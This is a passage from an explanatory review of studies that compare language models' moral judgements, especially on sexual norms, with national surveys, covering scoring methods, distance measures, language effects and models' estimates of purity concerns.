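| A fifth of countries | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.06 → 0.76 | 0.72 or 0.67 |
| A fifth of topics | 0.29 → 0.51 | −0.15 → 0.73 | 0.70 or 0.61 |

In the last column, the first figure is for the model trained on the World Values Survey and the second is for the one trained on Pew. Training improved the estimates even for countries whose answers were not in the training data. But it made the model worse at matching the English speakers, and a gap between Western and other countries remained. New topics were harder than new countries for the model trained on the World Values Survey, so a model trained on answers about divorce may do less well on questions about pornography.

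#### Later versions of the score

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* applied the method to newer models and rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest became −1 and the highest +1. Rescaling doesn't change correlations, but it gives every model the same range, even if one model's scores for homosexuality and theft barely differ and another's differ sharply. It also moves the zero point, so a score above zero no longer means that the approving ending was more likely. Rescaled scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is stricter or more lenient than the public.

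Many companies do not give outsiders the probabilities the method needs. For GPT-4o, the same study asked for ratings between −1 and +1 instead and analysed them separately because they come from a different process. Mohammadi and colleagues worked around the missing probabilities by requesting twenty one-token replies and counting how often the target appeared, but twenty replies are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a hundred from one in a million.

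### Reading the model's answer

Asking a model for a rating may give a very different impression of it than scoring it by log-probabilities. Mohammadi and colleagues tested 20 models, released between 2020 and 2025, both ways. For the ratings, they had each model recall the norms of the named country, reason briefly and then give a score, and they averaged five attempts. For every model, the ratings matched the surveys better than the log-probability scores did. The correlation rose by an average of 0.10 on the World Values Survey and 0.17 on Pew. On Pew, the small Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B ranked second from last by log-probabilities and fourth by direct ratings.

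Even on a multiple-choice question, a model's most probable first token may not match the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six open models 414 opinion questions and compared the most probable option letter with the text each model then wrote. The two disagreed 66 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13 per cent for the largest. Refusals were a major cause. A model can give option C the highest probability but then write that it has no personal opinions, and this could happen often with questions about sex.

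Another method is to ask the model the survey question many times and record its answers on the survey's scale. Wightman and colleagues asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77 per cent of questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15 per cent. The most frequent answer is therefore a fair summary of Claude Opus 4.6's answers but leaves out much of the variation in DeepSeek V4's.

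Treating the 20 runs as 20 survey respondents would give a poor estimate of the spread of human opinion. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested this outside morality by asking Llama-3.3-70B for flight destinations. The model named only two places across 300 separate requests, but listed 35 when asked once for a whole distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models could describe a distribution more accurately than their log-probabilities reproduced it. Asking for percentages therefore suits country estimates, but not stated judgements.

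The researcher can also let the model write freely and have a judge (a person, a set of rules or another language model) convert the text into a score. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand to train and test a language model as a judge. After training on 1,000 samples, it chose the right option for 99 per cent of test replies, compared with 35 per cent for the same model without this training and 55 per cent for simple text matching. An untrained judge could therefore skew the results by itself. For example, one judge might count a reply that calls premarital sex "a personal decision" as approval, while another might count it as neutral.

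Researchers must also decide how to handle refusals. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable reply in 21 per cent of runs, compared with about 1 per cent for Mistral Large. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers removed eight that at least one model had never answered, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. This is reasonable for a survey of general values, but in a study of sexual norms it could remove the questions that the study is about.

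### Choosing the reference population

A researcher who reports the "nearest country" can only choose among the countries in the survey. Ten of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey are European, so a fairly liberal model has many European countries it could match and few liberal countries elsewhere. Models can also be compared with groups or individuals instead of countries. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats and people over 65. Wightman and colleagues compared each model with 50,116 individual Europeans and Israelis, then averaged the results by country, income, religion and other traits.

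### Measuring the distance

Four measures are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same answers. In the formulas below, m is the model's number for an item and s is the survey's.

**Pearson correlation** (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and m̄ and s̄ are the averages:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Correlation can't detect compression, where a model understates the differences between populations. Suppose a model estimates that 41 per cent of Swedes, 48 per cent of Americans and 59 per cent of Indonesians condemn homosexuality, while the survey figures are 5, 39 and 93. The model has shrunk the gap between Sweden and Indonesia from 88 points to 18, yet the correlation is almost exactly 1.

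Researchers often pool all topics and countries into one correlation, which lets a model score well without any information about individual countries. On Pew's 2025 figures for affairs, pornography, abortion, homosexuality, divorce and contraceptives, a model that gave the international average for each behaviour regardless of country would reach r = 0.73, because people in every country condemn affairs more than contraceptives. GPT-2's rise to 0.83 after fine-tuning may therefore come more from learning how topics rank than from learning how countries differ.

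**Mean absolute difference** is the average gap between the model's number and the survey's over n items:

d = (1/n) × Σ |m − s|

It does detect compression, and the result is in percentage points. But it doesn't show direction, so a model that is 20 points too strict gets the same result as one that is 20 points too lenient. It also makes an uninformative model look like a country with middling opinions. If a model scored 50 on all six behaviours, its nearest match among the countries where Pew asked about all six would be South Africa, 14 points away, while Sweden would be 38 points away. A model can get midpoint scores by accident, since Mohammadi and colleagues entered the midpoint of the scale whenever they could not extract a number from a reply.

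Studies that use these two measures usually reduce each population to an average. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 then looks the same as one where everybody answers near the middle. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a question about religion. Among middle-aged American men, 37 per cent chose 10 and the rest were widely spread, while the model put 90 per cent of its probability on 5. Researchers have to compare whole distributions of answers to detect such a mismatch.

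**One minus Jensen-Shannon distance** does this, and Durmus and colleagues used it for GlobalOpinionQA. They ended each prompt with an unfinished sentence and an open bracket, so that the next token would be an option letter, and recorded the probability of each letter. For each country they calculated the share of respondents who chose each option. If p is the model's distribution, q is the country's and a is the average of the two, then:

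similarity = 1 − √[½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a)], where KL(p‖a) = Σ p × log₂(p/a)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly distribution a would predict data drawn from distribution p. The similarity is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues averaged this similarity over all questions. The answers of the one Anthropic model they tested were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

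The measure heavily penalizes small gaps between probabilities near zero. With answers on homosexuality grouped into "unacceptable" and everything else, Sweden and the United States are 34 points apart and have a similarity of 0.63. A model that gave "unacceptable" no probability would be only five points from Swedish opinion, but its similarity to Sweden would be just 0.84. Models that put nearly all their probability on one answer therefore score lower for overconfidence as well as for disagreement.

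One GlobalOpinionQA question was about sex between unmarried adults. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians called it morally unacceptable. The model assigned that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent and "depends on the situation" 67.3 per cent. When asked how a Russian would answer, it assigned 73.9 per cent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent to "acceptable", although 42.1 per cent of Russians had chosen "acceptable". So the model greatly understated disapproval by default, and naming the country made it exaggerate Russian disapproval.

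Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers, so it suits that question, whose options have no natural order, but works badly on a ten-point scale. Suppose everyone in a country answers 1, meaning that wife-beating is never justifiable. A model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 would both have a similarity of 0, even though 2 is next to the country's answer and 10 is at the opposite end of the scale.

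**Wasserstein distance** avoids this problem. Santurkar and colleagues chose it for that reason. One can picture each distribution as piles of earth along the scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. On a scale with K evenly spaced answers, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is:

W = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ |F(j) − G(j)|

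F(j) is the share of the model's answers at or below point j, G(j) is the same share for the population, and the sum runs over every point except the last. In the wife-beating example, the model that answers 2 is 0.11 away from the country and the model that answers 10 is 1 away. With only two possible answers, W is the gap between the percentage of the model's answers and the percentage of the population's answers that choose the first one.

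Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as equal. On a question about wife-beating, moving from 1 to 2 counts the same as moving from 5 to 6, although only the first move changes the answer from "never". Refusals are not on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left them out of the distance and compared them separately. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and another measure for the rest.

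#### What counts as close?

The distance between a model's answers and a population's is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared it with the distances between countries, using the average squared difference between answers on scales from 0 to 1. The United States and Britain were 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. A small Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the United States when he sampled its answers repeatedly, which is within the range for pairs of Western countries. When he took only the most likely output at each step, the distance rose to 0.188, well above the distance between Germany and Iran.

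Libovický also checked whether a model's answers correlate with each other the way people's do. For example, many people who want religion to play a larger role in society also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. For the Mistral model that came so close to American averages, the correlations between answers differed more from the American ones than those of any two countries in his comparison differed from each other. A model could likewise match a country's average answers on both premarital sex and homosexuality without combining those answers the way people there do.

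Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, even when the studies use the same dataset. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that its GlobalOpinionQA results can't be compared with those of other studies, because it selected different questions and built the model's answers differently.

### An invented example

A hypothetical model that always calls affairs morally unacceptable and never condemns pornography, abortion, homosexuality, divorce or contraceptives would score 100 on affairs and 0 on the other five. Its scores can be compared with national figures from Pew Research Center's 2025 survey. Sweden is the closest match of all the countries surveyed, with gaps of 23, 36, 5, 5, 4 and 1 points on the six items and a mean gap of 12.3. The mean gap is 29.8 points for the United States and 58.7 for Indonesia.

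If the model also refuses to write pornography and the researcher counts this refusal as condemnation, the score for pornography rises from 0 to 100, though the model's opinions have not changed.

| Items and scoring | Sweden | United States | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, pornography scored 0 | 12.3 | 29.8 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| All six, pornography scored 100 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
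| Affairs and pornography only, both scored 100 | 43.5 | 29.0 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Pornography only, scored 100 | 64.0 | 48.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

With all six items, Sweden is still the nearest country, because the four items on which the model is permissive outweigh the change. The model's answers are now further from Sweden's and slightly closer to those of the United States. On affairs and pornography alone, Indonesia would be nearest and Sweden almost four times as far away. On pornography alone, Indonesia and Nigeria tie for nearest. A researcher could therefore match the same model to Sweden or Indonesia, depending on which questions they chose and whether they counted refusals as opinions.

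Counting the refusal as an opinion is the worse of the two choices, because Pew asked people whether viewing pornography is wrong, not whether a writing assistant should produce it.

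## Which countries do models' own moral judgements resemble?

Most studies that compare models with moral surveys name a country in every prompt, so they measure the model's estimates of that country's views. Only studies that name no country can show whose views the model's own judgements resemble, but people often cite both kinds as evidence of Western bias.

### ChatGPT's nearest neighbours

One often repeated result is that ChatGPT's values are closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It comes from *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Atari, Xue and colleagues at Harvard gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories on 262 variables. To find which countries the model most resembled, they used hierarchical clustering,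 which joins the most similar members into groups and then joins the groups.

GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group contained Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

The popular version therefore leaves out the two nearest countries, which matters for sexual norms. Americans are much more likely than Britons to call homosexuality wrong, so a model can't be very close to both publics on that question. It can still be close to both on an average of 262 variables, most of which concern topics such as trust, migration, politics and the economy. The clustering doesn't show which country GPT would have matched on sexual norms alone.

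Atari and colleagues also correlated GPT's average answers with those of each population. The correlation was weaker in countries culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across 49 countries) and stronger in countries with higher income per head (r = 0.85) or a higher score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85). Wealth therefore predicted a country's resemblance to GPT at least as well as cultural similarity to the United States did, which makes Uruguay's top ranking somewhat less surprising.

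In a further check that is rarely repeated, the researchers reduced the survey to a few summary dimensions, called principal components, each capturing as much as possible of the variation left by the previous ones. GPT lay among the WEIRD countries on the first two components but was an outlier on the third and fourth. The researchers concluded that GPT is unlike any human population, and that its closest neighbours are WEIRD.

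### The cultural map

The other well-known comparison uses the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map plots each country on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which stress security and conformity and go with distrust of others, to "self-expression" values, such as autonomy, tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from "traditional" values (religion, authority, national pride) up to "secular-rational" ones.

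*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) lists the ten survey indicators that a country's position depends on. Eight of them are happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion. The other two are indices: one measures whether people put economic and physical security before freedom and participation, and the other measures whether they want children to learn independence rather than obedience and faith.

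Researchers standardise everyone's answers, extract two principal components, and rotate them so that each depends mainly on its own set of questions. They then convert the results to the scale of the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions, and PC1 and PC2 are the two components. A country's point is the weighted average of its respondents' points. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists homosexuality under the horizontal axis and abortion under the vertical one. If a model rates both as justifiable, its point moves up and to the right, into the corner with the most liberal European countries.

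*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five OpenAI models on this map, ranging from GPT-3 to the May 2024 GPT-4o. All five expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular country reduced the mismatch with that country's values but did not remove it.

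The finding is consistent with models having liberal sexual norms but doesn't establish that they do, because eight of the ten indicators have nothing to do with sex or reproduction. Answering that most people can be trusted and that it would sign a petition moves a model to the right on the map, whatever its answer about homosexuality. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also points out that some survey questions are about the respondent's experience more than about values. GPT-4o has no happiness to report and has never signed a petition, but its invented answers to those questions still affect its position.

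The map also leaves out most of the variation in people's answers. Greco and colleagues found that its two components account for 39 per cent. Two respondents who disagree about abortion can therefore occupy the same point if they also differ on something else, and so can a model and a country.

Work on newer models has so far found similar results. Greco and colleagues mainly used gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. When they asked it the map's questions without assigning it a character, its answers placed it in the secular, self-expression quadrant. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) extends the procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to models built for other regions, such as the Arabic-oriented AceGPT-7B. It uses ten versions of the system prompt for each tone of voice, which is sensible because a change of wording might shift a model's position on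 the map.

### Does asking in Arabic or Hindi bring out local norms?

People who write in Arabic mostly grew up in Arabic-speaking societies, so a model answering in Arabic might draw on their norms. If the same were true of other languages, companies could serve the whole world just by teaching their models more languages.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used the 13 "justifiable" questions that the World Values Survey shares with the European Values Study. Five are about sex, marriage or reproduction: homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce and casual sex. The shared questions don't include sex before marriage, the topic on which countries disagree most. Using the surveys' own translations, they asked each question ten times in each language,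 without naming a country, and averaged the answers.

Each country's score is an average across languages, weighted by each language's share of the survey interviews there. Nigeria's score, for instance, is 55 per cent English, 28 per cent Hausa, 14 per cent Yoruba and 3 per cent Igbo.

Changing the language changed the model's answers, sometimes substantially, but did not make them match local opinion. The languages that produced similar answers were not clearly related to each other. The model agreed most with opinion in English-speaking and western European countries. Elsewhere, the correlations were lower and the average gap on the ten-point scale was larger.

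Vicario and colleagues then examined the distances between countries. For countries A and B, with average answers aᵢ and bᵢ on n questions, the distance is:

d(A, B) = √[(1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²]

WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while countries within each group were mostly slightly further apart.

Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, casual sex and euthanasia account for most of that shrinkage. Whatever the language, the model's answers on these acts stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries. People in those countries are more accepting of the acts, so a model that answers in their range will be more permissive than the public in most other places. One passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive than local populations outside the West. That passage probably reverses the direction of the difference by mistake,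 since it contradicts the paper's own discussion and is hard to reconcile with where the answers cluster.

Prostitution was in a separate group with suicide and the death penalty. The model generally judged these more acceptable than people outside the WEIRD countries did, but the pattern was weaker because opinion varies widely within each group of countries.

Some of the compression comes from the method. Interviews in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia were conducted only in Arabic, so the model has a single set of scores for all seven countries. No language-based test could find a difference between Lebanese and Libyan opinion on divorce. This doesn't explain why the answers in Arabic fell within the WEIRD range.

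This kind of compression also differs from a bad country estimate. GPT-4o-mini's answer in Arabic was a judgement that most Egyptians would reject. It was not a factual mistake about Egypt, because nobody had asked the model to guess what Egyptians think.

#### Other evidence on language

Language also affects models' answers on other subjects. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model, so GPT's answers in Chinese tended to be more like Qwen's in Chinese than like GPT's own in English.

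This is compatible with the findings on GPT-4o-mini, because a language can change a model's answers a great deal without moving them towards the opinions of the people who speak it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared political answers in 16 languages on 14 topics. Two languages could produce very different answers on one topic and similar or even reversed answers on another, so no language had a fixed political lean. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with opinion surveys, and warn that a model that is good at a language does not necessarily know the culture.

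Vicario and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model's replies in a given language might not reflect the norms of the people who speak it. Companies select the text they train on, some text in smaller languages is translated from larger ones, and some societies have put far less of their writing online than others. A woman in Jakarta who asks in Indonesian about moving in with her boyfriend therefore can't assume that the reply will reflect Indonesian norms, though she may be glad if it doesn't.

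### Chinese-made models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) concludes that US values persist in Chinese models, which suggests that models do not simply take on the values of the country where their developers live. The study compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of respondents from the two countries, using the World Values Survey and a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory.

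Other researchers have found clear differences between Chinese and Western models. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models prioritized values such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritized relational values such as harmony. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot also had distinct cultural outlooks.

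These results can all be true. Suppose 40 per cent of Americans and 80 per cent of Chinese people condemn some act (the figures are invented), while an American model gives it a score of 20 and a Chinese model 35. A comparison of the models would show that the Chinese one is stricter, while a comparison with people would show that it is much closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion. All three studies are about general values, and a Chinese model could depart from the pattern on sex, where Chinese companies also have to consider their country's rules.

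### What models predict when the prompt names a country

Three 2025 studies by a research group at Utrecht University are often cited in this debate. All three measure models' estimates of opinion in different countries, but they are still relevant to the judgements models state as their own, because a model that estimates opinion outside the West poorly can hardly adapt its advice to it.

The June study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, found large differences between models. On the World Values Survey, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was −0.33, so Llama 2 tended to rate as more acceptable what people rated as less acceptable. Models trained to follow instructions generally did better, but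 larger models did not always do so.

Among the sexual items, the models made larger errors on homosexuality and abortion than on casual sex and divorce. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error across all models was 0.61 for homosexuality and 0.60 for abortion, or nearly a third of the whole scale, compared with 0.41 for casual sex and 0.39 for divorce.

The October study, EvalMORAAL, reports far better results for some of the same models.

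| Model and method | World Values Survey, June | World Values Survey, October | Pew, June | Pew, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rating | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, log-probability | 0.04 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.59 |

A change in prompting plausibly explains the results for the two OpenAI models. In June the researchers asked only for a number, while in October they had the model recall the country's norms and reason about them first. The result for Llama is harder to explain. Both studies scored it from the probabilities of approving and disapproving endings, and the most visible change is that the October study replaced two of the five pairs of endings. If that can turn no relationship into a fairly strong one, log-probability scores are too fragile to show which countries' norms a model captures.

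#### Higher approval and smaller differences

The July study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, is the usual source for the claim that models are more approving than the public. On a scale from −1 to 1, the public's average score across the World Values Survey's 19 acts was −0.58, while the five models' averages were between 0.10 and 0.47. Sex before marriage scored −0.24 in the surveys and 0.66 with BLOOM, a multilingual model. Homosexuality scored −0.40 in the surveys and 0.87 with BLOOM. GPT-2 Large was the only model with a negative score for homosexuality, at −0.09.

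However, the claim of higher approval is weaker than it looks, because these numbers are in different units. The survey score is an average answer, whereas the model's score is a difference between log-probabilities, which has no fixed upper or lower limit. The model's score could also be positive because approving phrases are more common than disapproving ones in English, whatever the topic.

The same problem affects the claim that models show smaller differences between countries. One can avoid it by checking whether a model's estimates vary more between countries for sexual acts than for other acts, as people's answers do. The table compares the variance between countries for two sexual acts with the average for all 19 acts.

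| Source | Average of the 19 acts | Sex before marriage | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.209 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| OPT-125M | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| BLOOM, 0.56 billion parameters | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

These models failed to reflect how much countries disagree about sex, whatever the unit of measurement. In the surveys, countries vary nearly three times as much on the two sexual acts as on the average act. In the models, eight of the ten figures for those two acts are below the model's own average. In Qwen and BLOOM, homosexuality even ranked among the acts on which countries agree most.

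The study also asked the models directly whether people in two named countries judge an act similarly. All five were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and GPT-2 Large and Qwen each gave nearly the same answer to every question. But all five had fewer than a billion parameters, which was tiny even in 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the models that people now consult.

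#### The gap between regions

The 20 models that Mohammadi and colleagues tested in EvalMORAAL are a better guide, though developers have since replaced most of them. Claude 3 Opus matched the World Values Survey best, with a correlation of 0.90. Correlations averaged 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, and were weakest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

Part of that gap might be statistical. A correlation depends on differences between topics, and these are small in a country where people condemn nearly everything. If Nigerians rate most acts close to "never", a small error can change the order of the acts and lower the correlation. The same error would lower it less in Sweden, where opinions on premarital sex and bribery are at opposite ends of the scale. The average error for each region, in points on the scale, would help show how much of the gap is real.

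The models also disagreed with each other. The researchers flagged 348 cases in which scores for the same country and act were at least 0.38 apart. In 70 per cent of these, the models split into two groups, typically one permissive and one restrictive. The splits often concerned homosexuality, abortion or divorce in strongly religious countries. In each split, at least one group must have been some way from local opinion, but a single Western assumption shared by every model can't explain all the errors.

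### Liberal Europe, or nowhere in particular?

The evidence on stated judgements has two possible explanations. Models may have absorbed the outlook of the rich, liberal countries of north-western Europe and culturally similar English-speaking countries. Or they may give a bland, tolerant answer to any question about private life, which matches no population's views but happens to be closest to those of the most tolerant populations.

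A nearest-country test has trouble distinguishing a model that has absorbed a country's norms from one that is permissive about everything. If a program answered "acceptable" to every moral question, its answers on homosexuality, abortion, pornography, divorce and contraception would differ from Swedish opinion in Pew's 2025 survey by an average of 10 percentage points, and from Indonesian opinion by 69. A researcher could report that the program has Swedish values, although it contains no information about any country.

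Some evidence suggests that models really have absorbed the outlook of particular societies. Atari and colleagues asked GPT which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A tendency to avoid giving offence can't explain this result, because no answer in the task is more tolerant than another.

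But the models' answers to moral questions, taken together, don't match any country's. GPT-4o-mini was about as permissive as Westerners on homosexuality and divorce. Vicario and colleagues found that it judged fare-dodging, tax evasion, bribery and false benefit claims much more harshly than the public did almost everywhere, including in the West. It often answered near the middle of the scale on political violence, which people in every part of the world reject. The early Anthropic model tested on GlobalOpinionQA also differed from the public on sex between unmarried adults, strongly favouring the answer "depends on the situation".

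The second reading therefore seems to describe the tested models' moral answers better, even if much of their training material is Western. It would also explain why language makes so little difference on the sexual items, since a model that tends to tolerate private choices can do so as easily in Hindi as in English.

For sex, the most useful questions would be about acts that liberal Europeans disapprove of. Most Swedes condemn affairs, and a sizeable minority condemn pornography. A model that had absorbed Swedish norms should firmly condemn affairs and express some doubt about pornography, while a merely tolerant model would probably accept pornography and be lenient about affairs. Neither act is among the World Values Survey's 19 acts or the cultural map's ten indicators.

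## Do models understand how much purity matters to other people?

A model that gives tolerant answers about sex could still predict accurately that many people would disapprove. Suppose a Dutch woman asks whether she and her boyfriend can share a room when they visit his parents in Morocco. The model can give useful advice without expressing disapproval, but it has to estimate accurately how strongly his parents are likely to feel. Their feelings probably come partly from a concern with purity, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire. Researchers have asked models to predict how people in different countries would fill it in, had models fill it in themselves, and looked for traces of purity in the numbers that models compute internally.

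### What the purity scale asks

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MFQ-2, a revised version of the standard questionnaire for Moral Foundations Theory. It has 36 statements, six for each of care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Their score for each foundation is the average of its six ratings.

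The team started with 116 candidate statements and cut them to 50 after trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. In May 2021 it put those 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, then dropped 14 that did not belong clearly to one scale. These are the six surviving purity statements, in paraphrase:

| Purity statement | Loading on the purity factor |
|---|---|
| Chastity is an important virtue | 0.84 |
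| I admire people who stay virgins until they marry | 0.79 |
| An acquaintance's odd but harmless sexual fetish would make me uneasy | 0.48 |
| Casual swearing upsets me | 0.29 |
| Natural medicines are better than chemically identical synthetic ones | 0.25 |
| The body is like a temple with something sacred inside | 0.21 |

The loading measures how closely answers to a statement follow what the purity statements have in common, after allowing for the other five scales. Researchers usually want a loading of at least 0.30. Only the three statements about sex reach that level, and answers to the temple statement follow the authority factor (0.37) more closely than the purity factor. The factor the team named purity therefore mostly measures attitudes to chastity, although the scoring weights all six statements equally.

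### Where purity scores are high

Egyptians had the highest average purity score of the 19 populations and the Irish had the lowest. The table compares seven countries' purity scores with their averages across all six scales.

| Country | Purity | Average of the six scales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.19 | 4.18 | 0.0 |
| Nigeria | 3.80 | 3.91 | −0.1 |
| Russia | 3.25 | 3.71 | −0.5 |
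| France | 3.09 | 3.71 | −0.6 |
| Mexico | 2.81 | 3.50 | −0.7 |
| Japan | 2.63 | 2.73 | −0.1 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 3.33 | −0.8 |

Saudi Arabia (3.98), Morocco (3.93) and the United Arab Emirates (3.74) were also near the top, and Chile, New Zealand and Argentina were near the bottom. Atari and colleagues compared the scores with an index of each population's cultural distance from the United States. Purity correlated with this distance at 0.43. Loyalty came next at 0.25, and none of the other four scales exceeded 0.18.

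Religion made an even larger difference. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Religious affiliation accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in individual purity scores, compared with 24 per cent of the variation in loyalty scores, the next highest share.

Differences in how people use rating scales could distort the raw scores. The Japanese gave lower ratings than everyone else on five of the six scales, including the one for care. They might be less concerned about morality in general, or they might avoid the top of a rating scale. If they avoid the top, Japan's purity score of 2.63 understates how much purity matters there. Egypt's score might overstate it, because people there gave high ratings to nearly everything.

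Purity was also the only scale that failed the team's check on whether people in different countries use the statements in the same way. Two people equally concerned about purity should give the same rating wherever they live. The researchers estimated a baseline rating for each statement in each country and would accept up to 25 per cent of these baselines being out of line. For purity, 39.5 per cent were. Many of the discrepancies came from Argentina and Chile, and the temple statement was the least consistent. Atari and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing national purity scores. A gap of 0.1 between two countries means very little, but the gap of 1.68 between Egypt and Ireland seems too large to be explained by wording.

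A commercial survey company recruited only about 205 people online in each country and balanced the samples by age, gender and political orientation. But people who answer online surveys in Nigeria or Egypt are probably more urban and educated than the general population.

### What models expect people to answer

The largest test of whether models can predict these scores is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). Graham and Atari had also worked on the questionnaire. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers had MFQ-2 answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other versions of OpenAI's models how the average person in each country would rate each statement.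 They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers.

To measure the overall error for a country, they used the Euclidean distance between the model's six estimates and the six human scores:

D = √[Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²]

Here mₖ is the model's estimate for scale k, hₖ is the human average, and the sum runs over the six scales. A model that was off by half a point on every scale would have a distance of 1.22, and so would a model that was right on five scales and off by 1.22 points on purity. The distance is also the same whether the estimates are too high or too low, so the researchers examined each scale separately too.

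The models overestimated some values, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. They tended to overestimate people's overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the models set purity too low in most countries, especially less Western ones, and that their estimates were furthest off in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) also single out the Middle East in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, a summary for a psychology conference.

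These models portrayed Moroccans as less puritanical than they are, though people might expect a stereotype to exaggerate in the other direction. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says that the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". The Dutch woman would therefore probably get advice that treats the sleeping arrangements too lightly.

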